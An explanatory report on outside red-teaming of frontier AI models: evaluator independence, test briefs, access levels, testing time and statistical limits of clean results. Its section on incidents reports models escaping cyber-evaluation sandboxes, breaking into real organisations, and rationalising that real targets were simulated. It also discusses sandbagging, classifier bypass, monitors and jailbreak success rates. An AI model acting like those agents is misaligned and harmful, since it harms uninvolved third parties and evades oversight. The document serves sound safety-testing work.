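Anthropic has since given up some control over what METR publishes. It could have vetoed METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section in its August risk report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led to only minor changes. Under newer terms, six METR employees who now work in Anthropic's offices can publish their conclusions without a veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic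 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) shows how much a developer can remove even when the evaluator may publish its conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. But METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done this, and it published its main conclusions with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check all of the reasoning, but they know that much of it is missing. Other testers should insist on the same right, since it doesn't require the developer to reveal any secrets.

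OpenAI's embedded assessors can also publish after the company redacts confidential information, but they are less free to follow up leads. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, argued that auditors need an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, though this still leaves the company in control of which conversations take place.

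Commercial testers have a more obvious conflict of interest. Leonard Tang, head of the red-teaming firm Haize Labs, told Sherwood News that models need a third-party tester with no such conflict. He also said that OpenAI had paid Haize Labs and that Anthropic was a customer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is unclear how well Accenture will meet these criteria, since it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

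Government testers don't depend on developers for business, but they have political superiors. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US centre, which the article calls CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some nonprofit evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

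All testers depend on someone for funding, so a developer that wants others to believe its results should choose testers with different funders. If a nonprofit, a government institute and a paid firm all find the same weakness, it is hard to attribute the finding to their funders' interests. If three firms that all want the developer's next contract find nothing, their result is less convincing.

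### Writing the brief

A brief should contain the policy the model is supposed to follow, a definition of a violation, examples and a reporting form. The policy alone is rarely enough, because testers will disagree about borderline cases.

For a rule against helping people impersonate a bank, the brief might count as a violation a ready-to-send message that poses as a real bank and asks for a password, but not an explanation of how customers can recognise one. The brief also has to say whether a sample message for staff training counts. Otherwise, one tester may report ten violations where another reports none, and the difference will reflect how they read the rule more than how the model behaves. Giving testers one example that breaks the rule and one that doesn't usually helps more than adding another paragraph of policy.

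Besides the prompt, response, category and severity, the form should have fields for the checkpoint, the settings, the number of failed attempts and any other comments. The number of failed attempts matters because a jailbreak that worked once in two hundred tries needs a different response from one that works every time.

Testers doing exploratory work need a looser brief. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early GPT-4, published OpenAI's instructions, which encouraged testers not to limit themselves to existing uses. When Labenz role-played a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating named leaders in the field, a response that a checklist of forbidden questions might well have missed.

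### How instructions change the findings

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the wording of a brief matters. It first reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and identifies 13 ways their instructions differ. Some instructions are a single line, while others exceed five hundred words. The time allowed ranges from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the incentives include fixed pay, prizes and appeals to help make AI safer.

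The researchers then ran an experiment with AI attackers, using five real sets of instructions written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the three levels were the whole domain, loss of life, and loss of life with emphasis on one particular poison.

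This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 versions. The same model wrote 100 attacks for each version and refined them automatically against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. After some technical failures, 20,812 results remained.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail of the named risk | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
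| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of more specific instructions differed greatly between kinds of harm, which the averages don't show. The most specific instructions worked best only for psychological harm, succeeding 22.7% of the time against 20.7% for the broad ones. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. On GLM-5.2, the largest model tested, broad requests for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and specific ones 5.3%, probably because naming a severe harm triggers refusals. A tester with a very specific brief may therefore conclude that a model is well protected when a vaguer approach would have succeeded.

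Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms reflects the instructions as well as the model. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). The main patterns also held when a frontier model was the attacker and when one was the target. However, the four features in the table together explain only about 6% of the variation in outcomes, so better wording won't make up for bad planning.

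The findings on examples and definitions are the weakest part of the study. The researchers varied the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, but whether a version had examples or a definition depended on which of the five originals it came from. Something else about those originals could explain the difference. The study also used no human testers. A definition of harm may make an AI attacker or its target more likely to refuse, while a human tester learns from it what to report.

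Dropping definitions from briefs for human testers because of this study would therefore be a mistake. It is safer to conclude that briefs should include examples, though testers may copy them too closely, so some should work without any. A developer could also give half its testers a broad brief and the other half a specific one to see how much the wording affected the results, at almost no extra cost.

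Feffer and colleagues also want developers to disclose the instructions, or at least describe them along the 13 dimensions if the text could help attackers. Readers learn little from an attack success rate if they don't know what the testers had to look for.

### Protecting testers who see harmful material

Testers have to read the harmful text they elicit. According to Sherwood News, the early version of GPT-4 produced racist jokes, ideas for killing as many people as possible and letters threatening gang rape. Automation only partly reduces this exposure, because someone still has to check the results. When Feffer and colleagues reviewed their attacking model's output, they read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. They argue that researchers should plan for the well-being of such reviewers as they would for that of people who write the attacks themselves.

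Ren and colleagues found that red-teaming work, particularly moderating harmful content, falls disproportionately on marginalised groups, often with little support from their organisations. One of the two women they interviewed said she felt uncomfortable when a male colleague presented material on detecting pornography to the team. She said the atmosphere was much more normal when a female colleague presented.

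Protection for testers is much less developed than protection for confidential information. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published cover confidentiality and publication in detail but include nothing about exposure to disturbing material, although the full contracts may. A developer should at least tell testers before they sign what they are likely to see, let them refuse a topic without losing pay, limit the hours anyone spends on the worst material, and pay for counselling. Individual experts most need these terms in writing, because they have no employer to support them and a non-disclosure agreement may stop them from talking to friends about what they read.

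## Giving testers access without creating new risks

Testers who can use only the public chatbot can't tell whether a model is unable to do something dangerous or just refuses to. Deeper access helps them find out, but it also gives people outside the company an unreleased model with fewer restraints, which they may run on their own systems. In 2026, models being tested broke into real systems belonging to organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

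### What each kind of access lets a tester conclude

Most outside testers have black-box access, meaning they send prompts and read the replies without seeing the model's inner workings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that black-box access still leaves the developer several choices.

One question is whether testers can switch the classifiers off. If a model gives usable answers to 30 of 100 dangerous questions with its classifiers off and to 2 with them on, a tester who sees both results knows that the classifiers provide most of the protection and what an attacker would gain by getting past them. With only the second result, the tester might conclude that the model knows very little.

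A helpful-only version removes the model's trained refusals as well, so it gives the best black-box estimate of what the model can do.

Visible chain of thought helps a tester distinguish a real limit in a model's ability from a refusal or from sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test. According to OpenAI, some cases of sandbagging might appear only there. A written plan to fail on purpose is strong evidence of sandbagging, but the absence of one is weaker evidence against it than it used to be, because Astra has so much control over its written reasoning.

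Grey-box access gives testers some internal signals, such as each classifier's response. That response shows whether a filter or the model itself blocked a request, so testers know what to attack next. Real attackers don't see these signals, so a successful attack shows that a weakness exists but not how quickly an outsider would find it.

Another signal is the log-probability of each token (a word or part of one), which records how likely the model was to write it. If a model would give a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who can only sample replies may need tens of thousands to measure that rate. A tester with log-probabilities can calculate it by combining the values for the answer's tokens.

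Fine-tuning access lets testers retrain the model on their own data, which brings out abilities that prompting misses and gives a more reliable upper limit on capability. This access matters most when users could do the same, because the weights are public or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. White-box access goes furthest, letting testers read and change the model's internal activity. This may expose sandbagging that is not evident from the model's written output.

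Rate limits can undermine any of these arrangements because testers with a small allowance will often miss attacks that rarely succeed. An attack that works once in 200 tries on average has only about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

OpenAI offers some assessors zero-data retention, under which it keeps no record of their prompts or the replies. This prevents the developer from training on the test questions and lets a government use sensitive material. But the developer also can't review the runs later, so the tester has to keep good logs. Anthropic found its own incidents, described below, by rereading stored transcripts.

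Background documents help testers interpret what they see. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may show that a model declined a task because it was instructed to, not because it lacked the ability. Information about the training data suggests which abilities to look for. The developer can also share anything from an assurance about its own test results to complete transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With full transcripts, METR could have checked how good the internal testing was.

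### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these options into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and switchable classifiers | Fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to classifiers |
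| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Tool configurations, detailed test methods | Breakdown of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

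Charnock and colleagues intend the levels to clarify the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. They match the levels to the code's three standards: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways.

The labels are a little misleading. The paper describes AL1 as black-box access with "minimal information", yet AL1 includes the design and performance figures of the safety filters, which the paper elsewhere counts as substantial disclosure. Access in practice has also fallen short of AL1; outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

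The paper also reports that testers often get information they can't verify, and that what they get varies from one model to the next. No developer appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, or to have allowed testers more than 20 business days. No outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. These findings come from public documents up to January 2026, so private arrangements may have been better.

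Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach". That seems right, since developers have already provided most of its parts, though not necessarily together or to the same testers. The harder problem is that one kind of access rarely makes up for another. A complete description of the training data won't reliably reveal a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), and a tester with one week can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal reports. A developer that claims an access level should therefore report the model access, information and time separately.

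Some developers have since promised testers more access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but according to NPR, the pilot of embedded assessors appears much more restrictive.

### When the released version is not the one testers had

Developers often keep changing a model while outsiders test it. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly in 20 business days. A longer test gives better results, but the version tested may differ more from the one customers get.

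Some findings from an early checkpoint are more useful than others once the model changes. If a jailbreak worked on the early checkpoint, the developer can try it again on the later version. A failed attack is much weaker evidence about the later version, because further training can weaken refusals as well as strengthen them. Similarly, a model that scored low on a capability test may score higher after more training.

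Test results can depend as much on the software around the model as on its weights. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production system prompt and surrounding software. A developer could therefore give testers the right checkpoint and still get a very misleading result if the surrounding software differs from what will be deployed.

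The developer doesn't need to repeat the whole campaign for every new version, but it does need evidence that the differences between the tested version and the release version are unimportant. It should first list what changed, including the training, system prompt, tools and classifiers. Someone, preferably the outside testers, should then rerun every attack that worked, the ones that nearly worked and a random sample of the rest on the release version. The developer should publish the results for both versions.

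Testers need to repeat an attack many times to show that it rarely works. If an attack fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 failures in a row, this upper limit falls to about 3%, and after 1,000 it falls to about 0.3%.

The developer should also keep the tested version available and decide beforehand how large a difference from that version would send the model back to the testers, because almost any difference can seem small just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable access lets others replicate a result and makes it harder for a developer to report only its best runs. A signed assurance that nothing important changed is easier to provide, but outsiders can't verify it.

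### Why developers hold back, and what they can do about it

One fear is theft of the weights, since a thief could run the model without safeguards. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's architecture, and access to activations and gradients might let a skilled attacker recover some parameters.

Access can also lead to leaks, because a tester's notes may contain working jailbreaks, weaknesses in the classifiers or hazardous details about pathogens. Evaluators who work for several developers can pass on know-how without meaning to. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, though Charnock and colleagues treat this as an extreme case.

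Access can also leak without a malicious tester. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had reached Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, through a vendor's environment. The group reportedly got in within days of the model's limited release (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). The report did not concern red-teamers, but anyone who hosts access to such a model faces the same risk.

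The best protection against theft is to keep the weights on the developer's servers. Testers can do a good deal of grey-box and even white-box work through a programming interface or at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues also recommend accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each tester needs, and logs of who opened which file. For the most sensitive documents, they suggest screened staff and supervised reading rooms. Secure enclaves (protected computing environments) could let testers analyse a model without exposing its secrets, but they still require every party to be online at once and need to become more efficient for large computations.

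These measures protect model weights better than they protect knowledge, because testers still know any jailbreaks they find after their access ends. To limit that risk, developers depend on confidentiality agreements and on having time to make repairs. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix problems before findings are published.

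Charnock and colleagues believe that developers can probably manage the security risks and extra staff work that tester access creates. They rely largely on practice in other industries, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, so their case is plausible but not yet tested on the deepest kinds of access. They also list reputational damage among the risks, but that is a poor reason to restrict testers, because their job is to find problems.

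By default, OpenAI gives assessors models it considers ready for the public, and it provides deeper access when an evaluation needs it. Testers who want deeper access should therefore explain what they couldn't conclude without it, such as whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. A specific reason like this is harder to turn down than a general request for openness.

### How models under test reached real systems

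In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed incidents in which models left the bounds of a cyber evaluation. In all three, the testers had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

In an internal evaluation, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking tasks, in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access. The sandboxes could reach an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. Agents exploited flaws in the service to get online and to leave messages for one another. Some then broke into Hugging Face, to look for solutions to their tasks, and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

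OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission, but the people who handled an outage of the same service in early July did not understand how serious this was. They rebuilt the service and OpenAI resumed the evaluations. The agents were online again by 8 July, and OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own models until 20 July.

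OpenAI's investigation identified 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed kept looking for other ways.

The other finding is that OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be a little optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

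OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the company found, the earliest in April, in which Claude models broke into three organisations from test environments belonging to the security company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

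The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website, and it attacked the real one. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
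- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

The third case involved the UK institute AISI, which had deliberately given agents the internet access a real attacker would have. On 28 July, it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The legal news service Out-Law reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

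One environment had a hidden route to the internet, one was open by mistake and one was open on purpose. Cutting off the internet properly would have prevented much of the damage, but the open connections don't explain why the models kept going. Anthropic's explanation changed within a month. In July it considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed poor operational security but added two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later account fits the evidence better because it helps explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the company it had reached was real.

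### What the developers changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before resuming it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger sandboxes and a network designed so that one compromised service can't open a path to the internet.

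OpenAI now requires monitoring for every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they should pause the run. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to a monitored run's computing cost, which a small outside tester may struggle to afford unless the developer pays.

Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October OpenAI ended internet access for frontier models during training. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new offline environments. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the findings. A capable model may therefore find openings in a sandbox that human engineers consider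 sealed.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its internal ones. For internal evaluations, it built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape the sandbox, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent internal runs found no sandbox escapes but did find configuration errors that models had used. Anthropic resumed outside cyber evaluations only after setting out practices for partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

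The AI Security Institute (AISI) also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its evaluations before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

### What an outside tester should check before starting

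Anthropic's practices for partners are the most concrete guidance so far. They apply to cyber evaluations that partners run on their own infrastructure, but most would suit any test of an agent with tools. Together with the incidents, they suggest the following checks:

- Test the network connection yourself before every evaluation. The only outside connection should be to the model's programming interface, and the access keys should stay outside the sandbox. Agree in writing with the developer who is responsible for this, since Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood the arrangement.
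- Look for indirect routes, such as a shared service that can itself reach the internet or that lets separate agents leave messages for one another.
- Have the model try to escape first, with no internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Tell it to stop and report if it succeeds, and have a person watch closely.
- Confirm that every task has a solution and that its target is online.
- Check that fictional companies don't share a name or web address with real ones.
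- State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if somebody has misconfigured the network. "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.
- Run a live monitor that knows the scope of the test and can end a run. Decide who answers its alerts, including at night.
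- Keep complete logs, especially under zero-data retention, and agree whom to notify if a model reaches someone else's system.

Clear instructions made attacks less frequent in AISI's simulated test of Astra but did not stop them all. Evaluators may run the same task thousands of times, and at the remaining rate, 5,000 runs would still produce about 20 attacks.

A short trial cannot replace monitoring. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, so a pilot of a few hundred runs would almost certainly have included none. However, a simple connection test before the first run could have revealed the open network.

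Some evaluations need internet access to be realistic. For these, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. If they can't, the evaluator should use a simulated internet, because a live test could harm people who never agreed to take part. The result will be less certain, since the model may detect the simulation.

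## How much testing is done: days, hours, attempts and computing power

Developers and testers report the amount of testing in four ways. The testing window is the calendar time between when a tester gets access and when they have to report. Tester-hours are the total hours worked by all human testers. The number of attempts is how many times a person or program tried to reach the same goal. Computing power, usually given in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip), measures the size of an automated campaign.

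A red-teaming campaign can look large or tiny depending on the unit used to measure it, and some accounts give no unit. For example, in its summary of tests of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic mentions "internal and external red-teaming of the model's cyber safeguards" without saying how much was done.

### Why one measure cannot replace another

A team of seven can put in 1,000 tester-hours over 20 working days, and a team of 42 can do so in three, but the smaller team will probably find more. It has time to study the first week's results, build a tool to exploit a promising weakness and use it in the third week. The larger team has time only for methods its members already know, and many of them will try the same ones.

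The length of a testing window doesn't show how many attempts testers made either. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly hit its cap on requests. Suppose the cap leaves one team two requests a minute, and each attempt at an attack on an agent takes 200 requests. The team can complete 43 attempts in three days of nonstop testing. If all 43 fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

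In Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests of GPT-6 Astra, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% alone doesn't determine the chance of success in 100 attempts. If every attempt in every scenario has the same small chance of working (about 0.6%), the attacker succeeds in about 45% of scenarios by the hundredth attempt. If attacks instead always work in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the others, the figure stays at 8.5% regardless of the number of attempts. The actual figure is probably between these two. OpenAI also published estimates for one and ten attempts, and how quickly the estimates rise with more attempts indicates which case is closer.

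Computing power is the hardest of the four measures to interpret. OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of its automated red-teaming of Astra used 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, and a single one would need nearly 23 years to do this work. The estimate covers only the replies of the model under attack, not the models that wrote the attacks or the ones that helped them, so the full effort was larger.

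Even a complete figure would be hard to compare with last year's. A bigger model that reasons for longer uses more GPU-hours to answer the same number of attacks, which makes the campaign look larger without making it more thorough. The figure can also hide improvements in the attackers. OpenAI says that newer ones such as GPT-Red, a model it built to attack other models, get more out of the same computing budget.

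The amount of work a tester can do in an hour also varies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on difficult biological problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The exercise measured capability in laboratory planning, which differs from breaking safeguards. But red-teamers use AI models too, so an hour of their time in 2026 may well produce several times as many serious attacks as an hour in 2023.

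### The published figures

Most of the testing windows below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from system cards and evaluators' own reports. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, then made spot checks and corrections, so any window that matters to a decision is worth checking against its original source. Many other models had outside testers but no published duration, and the list may not be typical of the industry.

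| Model and release | Testers | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 2026 | Participants in a biology capability exercise | 16 people in each of two scenarios, 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's automated attackers | 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, in one measured portion |
| | Gray Swan | Success rates for up to 15 attempts per scenario |
| | Apollo Research | 3 days |
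| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| | US CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| | US CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
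| GPT-5, August 2025 | Over 400 outside testers and experts | More than 9,000 hours |
| | Partners including CAISI and UK AISI, on biology | 5,000 hours |
| | METR | 3 weeks |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
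| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch |

The most informative figure for human effort is the total number of hours in GPT-5's system card, which averages about 22 per tester. A few testers may have worked for weeks and many for an afternoon. By comparison, the METR employee who found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring systems spent three weeks on them, or roughly 120 hours at full time.

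*Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the 5,000-hour figure in a passage on biological risk. These hours are probably part of the 9,000, though OpenAI doesn't explain how the two figures relate. If they are, more than half the hours went to biological risk, one of the four priority topics, and the rest were divided among violent attack planning, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The total alone doesn't show how much testing each topic received.

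OpenAI's account of Astra's outside jailbreak testing is less detailed and doesn't give the hours, number of testers or number of attempts for the four private firms. The computing figure is useful, but it describes OpenAI's own attackers, not the outsiders' work.

Some large numbers in system cards don't measure red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 early-access partners alongside its targeted tests of cyber and biology capabilities. Those partners gave feedback on real uses of the model and may have found failures, but they shouldn't be counted as people trying to break the safeguards.

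The reported length of a testing period can mislead when it is unclear whether the days are calendar days or working days. OpenAI reports in its o3 and o4-mini system card that METR's work spanned 15 days, while METR reports three weeks. Both are right if OpenAI counted working days. Similarly, "8 days" could mean six working days or eight, which is a significant difference over such a short period. The date access began is an even weaker guide to testing time, because testers may not have started at once or worked until launch.

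### The dispute over short windows

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says the same period is often necessary for substantially new systems.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest among recent models to the 20 working days in the Code. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That left 20 working days before the release date, but the evaluation took only three weeks. UK AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the Code's period. It had 8 days for Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier.

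Apollo Research's testing of Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a testing window that was too short for the experiments needed. Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, eight working days before it released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than these dates suggest. Apollo decided not to give any formal assessment because it expected that the necessary experiments would take significant time to develop.

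Declining was reasonable, because a short list of tests with good results would have looked like an endorsement, however many caveats Apollo attached. Seven months later, Apollo published its three-day results on Astra, along with its warning about the low rates of misbehaviour. Publishing results with a warning gives readers more information, because a bad result can be informative even when a good one isn't. But this approach depends on the developer repeating the warning along with the numbers, as OpenAI did.

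Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also said that the rising cost of computing power was making thorough tests unaffordable, since harder benchmarks need more of it. These problems compound one another, because a team with a week, a shared connection and a small computing budget can't fully use any of them.

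The published testing windows only partly support the complaint that testing time has shrunk. METR's windows at OpenAI grew from 6 days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's time on Anthropic's models fell sharply between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but US CAISI had about a week for both. With so few figures, and none for many models, it is hard to say whether windows have shrunk across the industry. The windows on record are short, though, with nearly all below 20 business days.

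According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with one to three weeks can run public benchmarks, use prompts and attack methods they already have, and find the obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model, build the software an agent needs to show its full ability, or rerun tests that broke. If detecting a dangerous ability requires any of this work, testers will probably miss it, and their report will look the same as if the ability didn't exist.

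Developers have several reasons to keep evaluations short. A longer evaluation takes up more of the supervising staff's time, may delay a release while competitors launch their own models, and gives the model more time to change before customers get it. Anthropic acknowledged giving the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice", which suggests that it based the length of their testing more on its own schedule than on any view about how long testing should take.

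Safety can also be a reason to release a model quickly. If a new model resists attacks much better than the one already on sale, as in the Gray Swan figures for Astra and Sol, every week of delay leaves customers with the weaker one. But this applies only to risks that both models share. Astra's Critical-level cyber ability is a new danger, so delaying the release does not deprive customers of any protection against it.

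The length of the testing window also matters less for some kinds of work. OpenAI says that testers who return for several launches become familiar with its policies and safeguards and refine their methods over time. Such a team may need only three days to rerun its old attacks on an updated model and report which ones work, but finding out whether a new kind of agent will deceive its operators takes longer.

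Developers could shorten the final stage of testing without much loss if testing started earlier. Testers could build and debug their tools on an early checkpoint, then run them on the release version in a short window near the end. Charnock and colleagues add that richer information or deeper access, such as log-probabilities, can partly make up for having less time. Some evaluators want to start even earlier, during training.

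Developers also need time between the end of testing and launch to act on the results. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August, six days before the release. SecureBio finished its work on GPT-5.5 two weeks before that model's launch. Six days may be enough to adjust a classifier, but probably not to retrain a model, test it again and reconsider the release.

### What a clean result proves

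Suppose outside testers work for T hours and nobody breaks the safeguards. The previous section gave limits for a run of failed attempts, and the same reasoning works for hours.

If testers find successful attacks at a constant average rate of r per hour, and one discovery doesn't affect the next, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). This chance is about 5% when r is 3/T, and smaller when r is higher. So when testers find no successful attacks in T hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/T.

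For 1,000 clean hours:

- The upper bound is 3/1,000 = 0.003 successes per hour, or one per 333 hours.
- If 10,000 people then try for an hour each, they put in 10,000 hours.
- At the upper bound, they can expect 10,000 × 0.003 = 30 successes.

The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the testing can't rule out 30. To bring the figure down to one, testers would need 30,000 hours without a success, more than three times the total for GPT-5. Even one success may be too many for a universal jailbreak, because the person who finds it can post it for the other 9,999 to use.

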